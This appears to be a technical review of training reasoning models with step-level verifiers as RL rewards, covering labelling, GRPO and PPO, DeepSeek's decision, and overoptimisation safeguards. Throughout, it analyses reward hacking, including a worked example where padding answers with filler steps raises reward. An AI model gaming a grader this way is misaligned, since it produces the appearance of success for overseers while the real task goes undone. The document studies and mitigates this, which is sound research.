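# Training a reasoning model with a step-level verifier as the reward: how it destabilises, how the reward gets exploited, and which safeguards help

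## How a step-level verifier becomes a training reward

Large language models solve mathematical problems more reliably when they write out their working before they answer. Developers improve that working with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with higher rewards more likely. The simplest grader compares the final answer with a known correct one. A more ambitious approach is to use a step verifier, a second language model trained to score each step of the working. Most papers call it a process reward model (PRM).

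A step-level verifier is attractive as a reward because scoring every step gives more information than scoring only the final answer. But its scores only approximate the true reward, which is what the trainer wants the model to achieve (in mathematics, usually correct answers reached by sound reasoning). The model is rewarded according to the verifier's scores even when they are wrong.

### The policy and its graders

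The model being trained is called the policy. It writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the question and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one from that distribution. For grading, the answer is divided into steps, and the text up to the end of a given step is called a prefix.

Ordinary prose doesn't mark where a reasoning step ends, so each project picks a rule. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, list rule-based detectors, strict output formats and special tokens as the usual options. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines. Because the policy writes the text, it also controls how many steps there are to score.

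Three kinds of grader appear in this work:

- The answer check is a rule or program that compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. Papers also call it a verifiable reward or success reward.
- An outcome verifier (outcome reward model, ORM) is a learned model that scores a whole solution. Its training data are solutions with a mark for a right or wrong final answer, so it estimates what the answer check measures. Gao and colleagues found that it added nothing to training when the answer check itself was available.
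- A step verifier reads the question and a prefix and scores the latest step. In the standard form, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) sets out, the score lies strictly between 0 and 1. Every step therefore earns something, even a bad one.

### What a step label measures

A step verifier learns from labelled steps, and the labels come from several sources, including human annotators. The best-known human-labelled collection, PRM800K, holds 800,000 step labels, but *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the GRPO algorithm described below, puts the share of wrong labels at about 20%.

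Human marking is expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced it with sampling. They took a prefix, had a language model (the "completer") finish the solution $N$ times from that point, and compared the resulting answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the correct answer $a^*$. Two labels follow:

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}$$

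With eight completions, two of them right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25.

A human marker judges whether a step is valid, while sampling estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Wang and colleagues explicitly define a good step by this chance. The two methods can disagree in either direction, because the model completing the solution may recover from a false step, or may be too weak to finish a hard problem from a valid one. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on sampled labels produces a value model, which predicts eventual success, even though it is called a step verifier.

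The source of a verifier's training labels affects how well it finds errors. On ProcessBench, a verifier must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. It is scored by F1, here the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. A verifier trained on about 264,000 human-marked samples averaged 56.5. Training on 860,000 samples gave an average of 40.1 when the labels came from completions and 46.5 when they came from a large language model acting as judge. The order reversed when the same verifiers picked the best of eight answers, with accuracies of 65.9% for completion-based labels, 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for human labels. These gaps are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers beat all three at 66.2%. Still, a verifier can appear adequate at choosing answers and be poor at finding errors, which is the skill a training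 reward relies on.

Some repairs are simple. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the judge's labels and the labels from sampled completions placed the error at the same step. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the resulting verifier was about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. They also found that labels from sampled completions worked best with the most lenient threshold, which counts a step as correct if at least one completion from it succeeds.

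Formal proof checkers are another source of step labels. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a step counts as correct if its translation into the proof language Lean passes the checker. One step used the true fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$ but was labelled an error because its Lean translation named the library lemma in a form the installed version did not accept. The labels also mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it damages the solution. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not test this directly.

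How step scores should be combined into one number also depends on the kind of label. If each score is the probability that its step is valid, it makes sense to multiply the scores or take the lowest. If each score is a forecast of final success, the last one already accounts for all the earlier steps, and Zhang and colleagues found that using it alone worked best for such verifiers. Reinforcement learning instead adds the scores by default. Adding validity scores roughly counts the valid steps, and adding forecasts counts the same forecast repeatedly, so either total grows with the number of steps.

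### From scores to an update

The policy has parameters $\theta$, and training adjusts them to raise the expected total reward $J(\theta)$. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the standard update, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the policy gives that token. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability makes the token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ sets how far to move and reverses the direction when it is negative.

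The advantage of the token at position $t$ is its return minus a baseline. The return is the sum of all rewards from position $t$ to the end. Earlier rewards are excluded because a token cannot affect what came before it. The baseline is the return expected from that point before the token is chosen. Subtracting it makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average. A token with a high return can still become less likely if the baseline was higher.

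Step scores slot into this easily. As Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, formalise it, the last token of each step carries the verifier's score as its reward and every other token carries zero. Gao and colleagues combine this with the answer check in an objective that most of the later experiments vary in one way or another. With an explicit weight for each part, it reads

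$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r(q, p^{(k)}) \;+\; c\cdot \text{Correct}(q,s) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid q)}\Big]$$

The first term adds up the verifier's scores $r$ over the $K$ prefixes $p^{(k)}$ of the answer $s$ to question $q$. The second is the answer check. The third is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the policy from before training. Gao and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, $c = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so a correct final answer added slightly more to the reward than five perfect steps.

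Nearly all of this literature uses one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in the baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a value model alongside the policy, usually of comparable size, to predict the return from any prefix. PPO also reuses each batch of answers for several updates. To limit the incentive to move any one token's probability too far, it drops a token from the gradient once the ratio of its new to old probability rises above $1+\varepsilon$ with a positive advantage or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ with a negative one.

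GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps the limit and drops the value model. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Plain GRPO gives every token in answer $i$ the same $A_i$, so it does no credit assignment, which means dividing an answer's reward among its steps. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for step rewards, which normalises each step score against all the step scores in the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO runs often sample far more answers per question than PPO runs do, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing answers within the group.

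### Four answers to one sum

Suppose the question is 17 + 25 + 38, and the policy produces four answers. The step scores in brackets are invented. The advantages follow the GRPO formula without the KL penalty.

| Answer | Working, with invented step scores | Answer check | Advantage from answer check | Summed step scores | Advantage from summed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 + 25 = 42 (0.9); 42 + 38 = 80 (0.9) | 1 | +1 | 1.8 | 0 |
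| B | 17 + 25 + 38 = 80 (0.9) | 1 | +1 | 0.9 | −0.92 |
| C | 17 + 25 = 42 (0.9); 42 + 38 = 70 (0.2) | 0 | −1 | 1.1 | −0.71 |
| D | The task is to add three numbers (0.9); they are 17, 25 and 38 (0.9); the order does not matter (0.9); 17 + 25 = 32 (0.3); 32 + 38 = 70 (0.4) | 0 | −1 | 3.4 | +1.63 |

Under the answer check, the update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. Under summed step scores, it leaves A's likelihood unchanged, lowers that of the correct answer B the most, and raises only that of D, which is wrong. The problem comes from adding up the scores, since the verifier made no serious mistake. It gave both arithmetic slips low scores, and the three opening sentences of D are valid.

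Putting the answer check back in, with the weights of Gao and colleagues, changes the totals to 6.8, 5.9, 1.1 and 3.4, so the two correct answers score highest again. But the answer check can add at most 5, while the sum of step scores has no upper limit. Four more sentences like the first three in D would raise D's total to 7.0, above A's.

The step-level version of GRPO gives a different result again on the same numbers. The ten step scores average 0.72, so each filler sentence is only slightly above average and D's two poor steps are well below it. The opening step of D then gets an advantage of −0.72, against +1.29 for the opening of A. This ranks the two openings correctly, but filler still helps a little, and nine more such sentences would lift D's opening above A's. The same scores can therefore push the policy in opposite directions depending on how advantages are computed from them,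 so a statement that a run "used a step verifier as the reward" leaves out a good deal.

### When every answer in the group fails

Given these hazards, one might stay with the answer check. Its weakness shows on hard questions. If all $G$ answers in a GRPO group are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the policy nothing. This is signal starvation. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give its probability for a question that the policy answers correctly with probability $p$:

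$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$ this is about 0.66, so about two in three groups are useless. At $p = 0.5$ it is under 1%. The formula also covers groups in which every answer is right, but the model needs no more practice on those questions.

Before training, Agrawal and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, got zero reward on every sampled answer for 45.6% of the questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and for 82.9% in the harder DAPO-MATH set. One epoch of GRPO reduced these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model did barely better before training, at 41.7% and 79.2%. When every answer to a question gets zero reward, the KL penalty still affects the update, so the policy drifts back towards its reference model on the questions it most needs to learn.

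One remedy is to sample more answers per question. With the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used, the probability that every answer is wrong at $p = 0.05$ drops to about 4%, but this takes eight times as much sampling as a group of 8. Another is to discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does with a rule taken from a GRPO variant called DAPO. This makes the updates less noisy, but the policy still learns nothing from the questions it always fails.

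A step verifier can provide a training signal even on questions where every sampled answer is wrong. Four wrong answers rarely get identical step scores, since one may set the problem up correctly and slip at the end while another goes wrong in the first line. The scores rank the answers, and they can also credit the correct early steps of an answer separately from its later mistakes. However, Agrawal and colleagues found that a strong verifier's scores agreed reasonably well with actual correctness on MATH problems but much less well on DAPO-MATH. The verifier is therefore less reliable on the kind of question where checking the final answer most often gives no training signal.

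### Telling the failures apart

Training runs that use a step-level verifier as the reward go wrong in three ways that people often treat as one problem. Training curves distinguish the three fairly well if they track other metrics as well as the reward.

In reward exploitation, or reward hacking, the verifier's score rises while accuracy under the answer check stalls or falls. Detecting it requires tracking both measures, because the run looks successful from the verifier's score alone. Pan and colleagues explain that the risk grows during training because the verifier learned from a finite set of solutions, and each update can move the policy's writing further from them, so the verifier has to extrapolate. The gradient stays normal throughout because the policy is still learning quickly, even though it is learning the wrong thing.

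Training collapse is a sudden and lasting loss of accuracy or of coherent output. Entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is the metric to watch. *What Broke & Why* (2026) includes a catalogue of failed runs. In a typical collapse, entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, all the answers to a question become identical, and the distance from the reference model spikes, commonly between steps 20 and 50. Other runs train smoothly for about 80 steps before collapsing, which the catalogue attributes to a learning rate that stayed at its peak while entropy was falling.

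In signal starvation, the spread of rewards within groups vanishes and the gradient shrinks sharply. The catalogue lists this under collapse, as "advantage collapse", but traces it to the data and recommends filtering out questions that are too easy or too hard and drawing at least 16 answers to each remaining question. The spread of rewards also vanishes in a true collapse. The quickest way to tell the two apart is to read the samples, because a collapsed policy writes the same answer every time, while a starved one writes different answers that happen to earn the same reward.

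One failure can also lead to another. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO for several rounds on rubric-based rewards, which differ from a step-level verifier's rewards but can fail in the same ways. Up to the fourth round, the model exploited the reward, with its internal reward rising from 0.24 to 0.66 while its scores on outside tasks collapsed. Early in the fifth round, entropy dropped sharply and the KL distance from the reference model jumped to about nine times the previous round's maximum. From step 21, all four answers in each group were nearly identical, so the advantages were zero and the gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. For the remaining 50 steps, the KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference model, and the policy learned nothing more about the task.

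## The first training runs and DeepSeek's decision against step-level rewards

Most of the earliest attempts to train on step-level scores produced gains, but small ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, contributed to two of them. In January 2025 it published a strong reasoning model trained on mathematics without any step verifier, and its paper listed step verifiers among the approaches that had failed. The early results partly explain why.

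### Selection and imitation on school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They used a policy with 70 billion parameters and questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step according to human markers. Trace error captures faulty reasoning that final-answer error misses. For example, when asked how many face masks someone uses in two days, a model worked out that it was six a day, wrote that there are "2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the correct 12.

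Uesato and colleagues trained with expert iteration, which uses no policy gradient. The model samples many solutions, a selection rule keeps some, and supervised training teaches the model to reproduce those. Rejected solutions have no effect on training, whereas PPO and GRPO make low-scoring answers less likely. They tried three selection rules. With the answer check, they kept solutions whose final answer was right. With an outcome verifier, they kept the highest-scoring of 96 solutions. With a step verifier, they built each solution one step at a time, sampling 96 candidates for the next step and continuing from the highest-scoring one.

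The table gives results for models that had first learned to imitate human-written solutions. All figures are error rates in per cent.

| Selection rule in training | Final answer, single attempt | Final answer, majority of 96 | Final answer, verifier-weighted vote | Trace error, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Answer check | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
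| Outcome verifier | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Step verifier | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The step verifier did no better than the outcome verifier, and on single attempts it barely beat the answer check. The trace errors in the last column are too noisy to rank. For instance, the 3.4 becomes 0.0 if an error counts only when both markers agree on it, and 6.8 if one marker is enough.

The kind of feedback made a clearer difference for models that started from five worked examples in a prompt instead of thousands of human solutions. When these models were trained on the answer check alone, their final-answer error was 23.5%, close to the 22.3% from imitating human solutions, but their trace error was 19.8%, compared with 11.4%. Using an outcome verifier to pick the final solution cut the trace error to 12.4%, and also using it for selection during training cut it to 5.5%. The answer check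 was therefore enough to get answers right, but getting sound working required something that assessed the steps.

It is odd that an outcome verifier could provide this, since its labels record only whether the final answer was right. Uesato and colleagues had it make a prediction after every step. These predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a valid step than to work out the answer internally, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. The comparison was also uneven, because the step verifier was trained on 1,560 human-marked solutions and the outcome verifier on 96 samples per training problem.

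These runs had at most five rounds, and in those that began with human solutions, each round restarted from the same supervised model. This gave the policy few chances to drift towards text that the verifier would misjudge, so the absence of exploitation is only weak evidence that longer runs with a policy gradient would avoid it.

### Step scores enter the policy gradient

*Math-Shepherd* used sampled step labels in place of human ones, and was also an early test of step scores as a PPO reward. Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, using eight completions per step. They trained the verifier from Mistral-7B on hard labels. They then trained two policies, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, both already fine-tuned on the mathematics dataset MetaMATH. Each policy received a reward at the end of every step. The table shows accuracy in per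 cent, with one answer per question.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Imitating its own correct answers | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO, outcome verifier | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO, step verifier | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step-level rewards beat the outcome verifier in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But the table lacks a PPO run rewarded by the answer check itself, even though the training questions had known answers. The closest alternative, imitating sampled answers that pass the check, is a weaker method because it never penalises a wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that a step verifier can beat a learned outcome verifier, but not whether it can beat the answer check that the outcome verifier approximates.

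The same verifier was also more useful for choosing answers than for training. Step-level PPO raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH by 4.4 points to 33.0%, and using the verifier to pick among the trained model's sampled answers then raised it to 43.5%.

A few months later, *DeepSeekMath* applied the labelling recipe to GRPO, in the step-level variant that sums normalised step scores. Later experiments showed that a policy can exploit this rule by filling its answers with easy steps. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the step-level variant outperformed the outcome variant on two benchmarks, though the paper shows this as training curves and does not quantify the difference. Both variants again used learned reward models, so this comparison has the same limitation as the one in *Math-Shepherd*. The paper's main 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH after GRPO, but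 the description of that run does not specify which kind of reward it used, so its accuracy is not evidence for step-level rewards.

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) partly filled this gap in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama-2 models with PPO, using the answer check as the reward, and compared this with PPO using rewards from an outcome verifier, given either once at the end or after every step. The verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to a correct answer, so its step-by-step scores were forecasts, much like those of a verifier trained on sampled labels.

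The verifier reward made little difference. On GSM8K, after supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 44% with the answer check and 46% with either form of verifier reward, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 51% in all three cases. Without supervised fine-tuning, the models learned faster at first with the verifier reward but then fell behind. The smaller model ended at 32% with the answer check and 29% with either form of verifier reward, and the larger one ended at 41% with the answer check and 38% or 39% with the verifier reward, depending on its form. A cruder step-level reward, for matching the steps of a reference solution, lowered each fine-tuned model's score by about a percentage point. Havrilla and colleagues think it pushed the policy to memorise particular solutions.

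Havrilla and colleagues attribute the flat results to a lack of exploration. In their runs the policy mostly became more reliable at producing solutions it could already produce, and a finer-grained reward cannot help much if the samples contain nothing new. *DeepSeekMath* similarly reports that GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote among several answers, but not the chance that at least one was right. Havrilla and colleagues also needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 to stop their PPO runs from collapsing after about a hundred updates. They attribute the collapse to the task's unnatural text, in which broken sentences alternate with marked-up calculations.

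By early 2024, step-level rewards had a small and fairly consistent lead over learned outcome rewards. But none of these papers had shown that a step verifier worked better than checking the final answer as the reward in policy-gradient training, which was the comparison that mattered to anyone with a large supply of questions with known answers.

### What DeepSeek did instead

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason through GRPO alone. Its reward was the answer check plus an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. During 10,400 updates, with 16 answers per question, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The second, DeepSeek-R1, went through further stages of training, which kept the rule-based reward for reasoning tasks.

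The people who decided against step-level rewards knew step verifiers well. Peiyi Wang, the lead author of *Math-Shepherd*, was a core contributor to DeepSeek-R1 and, with Daya Guo, showed that outcome-based training produces long chains of reasoning.

An appendix on unsuccessful attempts gives three objections to step verifiers:

1. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling does not scale.
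3. A model-based step verifier "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training pipeline.

DeepSeek concludes in the appendix that step verifiers are good at re-ranking answers and guiding search, but that in its experiments their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the computing they required. The appendix gives no accuracy figures, training curves or examples of exploited scores to support this, so the objections can be judged only by their plausibility and by evidence from elsewhere.

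### Steps and labels

The objection that steps are hard to define is weak for mathematics if taken literally. Uesato et al. and Havrilla et al. split solutions at line breaks or sentences, and training worked. The objection is stronger for the text that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write. *Math-Shepherd* capped sequences at 512 tokens and *DeepSeekMath* at 1,024, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. It tried approaches, stopped and went back, and its use of the word "wait" jumped at one point in training.

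Both of the usual ways of labelling steps fail when a solution corrects itself. The human markers in Uesato and colleagues' study looked for the first major mistake, and every step from there on counted as incorrect, even one that repaired the mistake. A verifier trained on those labels would learn to penalise self-correction. When labels come from sampled completions, a mistaken step gets a good hard label whenever a completion recovers from it, so the verifier would learn to overlook the errors that need correcting. *DeepSeek-R1* does not spell this out, but it is the best argument for the paper's first two objections, because self-correction was one of the main things the policy gained from training.

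Length also makes sampled labels expensive. Suppose a solution has $K$ steps of equal length, and the labeller draws $N$ completions after each one, each as long as the part of the solution that remains. The labeller then has to generate

$$N\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

steps. The cost grows with the square of the length, so a solution 64 times as long, which is the ratio between the caps in *Math-Shepherd* and early DeepSeek-R1-Zero, costs about 4,000 times as much to label. Labelling only some of the steps would cut the bill, at the price of the fine detail that makes a step verifier attractive. The ProcessBench results of Zhang and colleagues, in which completion-based labels did worst, also support the worry about label quality.

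### Exploitation and cost

Neither problem with labels fully explains DeepSeek's policy, because for reasoning tasks the laboratory excluded all neural reward models, including outcome verifiers. An outcome verifier needs no definition of a step, and the answer check supplies its labels automatically. The only reasons the main text of *DeepSeek-R1* gives for the exclusion are exploitation and the resources needed for retraining. The second mostly follows from the first, since the verifier needs retraining when the policy has moved to text it cannot score reliably. *DeepSeekMath* had already retrained its reward model on fresh samples from the policy and reported a clear improvement, most of it in the first round. So DeepSeek knew of a remedy and decided that it was not worth the trouble at a larger scale.

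That makes exploitation the most important objection, but it also has the least direct evidence. To support the word "inevitably", the appendix cites a 2022 paper on over-optimising reward models, which studied scores for whole responses. The main text refers to DeepSeek's own observations but presents none for step verifiers. An earlier, more cautious wording, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), was that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. DeepSeek did document exploitation of a different model, which scored the helpfulness of the final summary that DeepSeek-R1 shows to users. DeepSeek responded by using preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage.

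*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports measurements of step-level scores in agents, which are language models that complete a task through a series of actions. When the step verifier was trained on 10,000 recorded attempts, the scores it gave on validation tasks kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. According to the paper, the likely causes were that the policy drifted too far from the attempts the verifier had learned from and that there were too few of those attempts. This supports DeepSeek's concern but also suggests that "inevitably" is too strong, since how soon exploitation begins should depend partly on how much data the verifier has.

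*DeepSeek-R1* names two kinds of reward that held up well against exploitation, and one of them comes from a learned grader, a language model that compares the policy's answer with a known correct answer. A step verifier usually has to judge the reasoning without such a reference, so the policy has more room to earn reward with text that merely looks right.

### How far the decision generalises

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that a policy can learn to reason very well without step-level rewards. Whether those rewards would have made the result worse is unknown, because DeepSeek published no matching run with a step verifier. Its failed attempts with a step verifier date from early in the project, when it was also trying policies with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. In DeepSeek's reinforcement learning runs, those smaller models made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves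 as their answers grew longer. The appendix does not give the size of the policy DeepSeek paired with a step verifier, so a weak policy may partly explain the failures.

Step scores provide a signal even when every sampled answer is wrong, but DeepSeek also needed that signal less than most. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's starting average on AIME was 15.6%, and for a question solved at that rate, the chance that all 16 answers fail is $0.844^{16}$, or about 7%. The model could hardly ever solve some of the questions, but it was still in a much better position than the small model of Agrawal and colleagues, which got no reward at all on nearly half of the much easier MATH questions.

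*DeepSeek-R1* says that its failures do not prove that step verifiers cannot produce good reasoning models. It also acknowledges that its method depends on a reliable reward, which is hard to build for tasks such as writing. Proofs are similarly difficult because they often have no final answer to compare. DeepSeek later returned to a learned verifier for proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2.

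## Limiting how far the model moves: KL penalties, early stopping, ensembles and clipping

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which DeepSeek cited for its claim that exploitation is inevitable, is also the source of the standard picture of how exploitation develops. The experiments, run at OpenAI, trained instruction-following models against reward models that scored whole responses, so the numbers don't carry over to step verifiers. The pattern has lasted, though. The training reward keeps climbing while the true score rises, peaks and falls. Most of the usual safeguards are meant to keep the policy in the range where the true score is still rising.

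### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring exploitation requires the true reward, which for response quality is human judgement, and that is too expensive to collect throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, then trained policies against the proxies with PPO and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

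They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy favours responses that it would rarely have written before. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning followed

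$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ governs the initial rise and $\beta$ the later decline. The researchers chose this formula empirically, as the best fit among several forms they tried. They note that it probably fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

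With the invented values $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), where the gain is about 0.90. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{2.5}$, a divergence of about 148 nats. It changes slowly near the peak. At a divergence of 10 nats it is 0.85, and at 40 it is 0.83, so stopping at half or double the ideal divergence would lose less than a tenth of the peak gain.

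Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to extrapolation. For example, a proxy may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error can't easily explain the decline. If the proxy score were the true score plus well-behaved independent noise, picking responses with higher proxy scores would still raise the true score on average, though by less than the proxy score.

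Larger proxies postponed the decline. In the reinforcement learning fits, the same $\alpha$ fit all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect. In the example, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106 and raises the gain from 0.90 to 1.55.

More training data also helped, though the researchers found no simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much fresh data made a difference that repeating the same data four times did not. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

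### Why the KL penalty acted like early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of different weights, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A heavier penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, and stopping an unpenalised run at that distance would have given the same gold score. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

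The mathematics of the penalty suggests why. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution for the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $r$ is the learned reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula divides every score by the penalty weight $\lambda$, whether the score is right or wrong. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the verifier overrates one by 0.5. That answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\lambda = 0.5$, and 148 times as likely with $\lambda = 0.1$. A heavier penalty reduces the damage from such errors, but also the benefit of correct scores.

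A KL penalty slows the model's movement towards the verifier's errors and early stopping halts it, but neither corrects the errors. Early stopping also requires some measure of true performance to decide when to stop. This is easy to get in mathematics, where a held-out set of questions with known answers is enough. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) goes further and scores every sampled answer with an exact verifier during training, which few real tasks allow.

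The KL penalty is particularly weak against exploits made of ordinary text. The objective in the Gao, Xu and colleagues paper gives step scores a weight of 1 and the KL term a weight of 0.1. With those weights, a filler sentence that scores 0.9 earns more reward than it loses to the penalty until its log-probability is 9 nats above the reference model's. At that point, the policy is about 8,000 times as likely as the reference model to write the sentence.

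KL divergence is also a poor measure of how much a policy has been optimised against its verifier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence to reach the same proxy score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ came close to the theoretical maximum reward for each level of divergence, while PPO and GRPO fell well short of it. A KL limit that is safe for one algorithm therefore may not be safe for another. A small, targeted change to the policy can also alter its behaviour a lot while staying within a tight KL limit.

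### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Later work has mostly supported the rise and fall but not the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The curve fitted well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so there is no strong reason to think the logarithm is meaningful.

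Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing rule for data. In their model, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond about $\log M$, extra divergence brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Ignoring the other constants, that 500-fold increase in data would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The experiments favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ clearly over $\sqrt{M}$, though for the smallest proxy they could hardly separate it from $\log M$. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, so the rule still needs a test in actual reinforcement learning.

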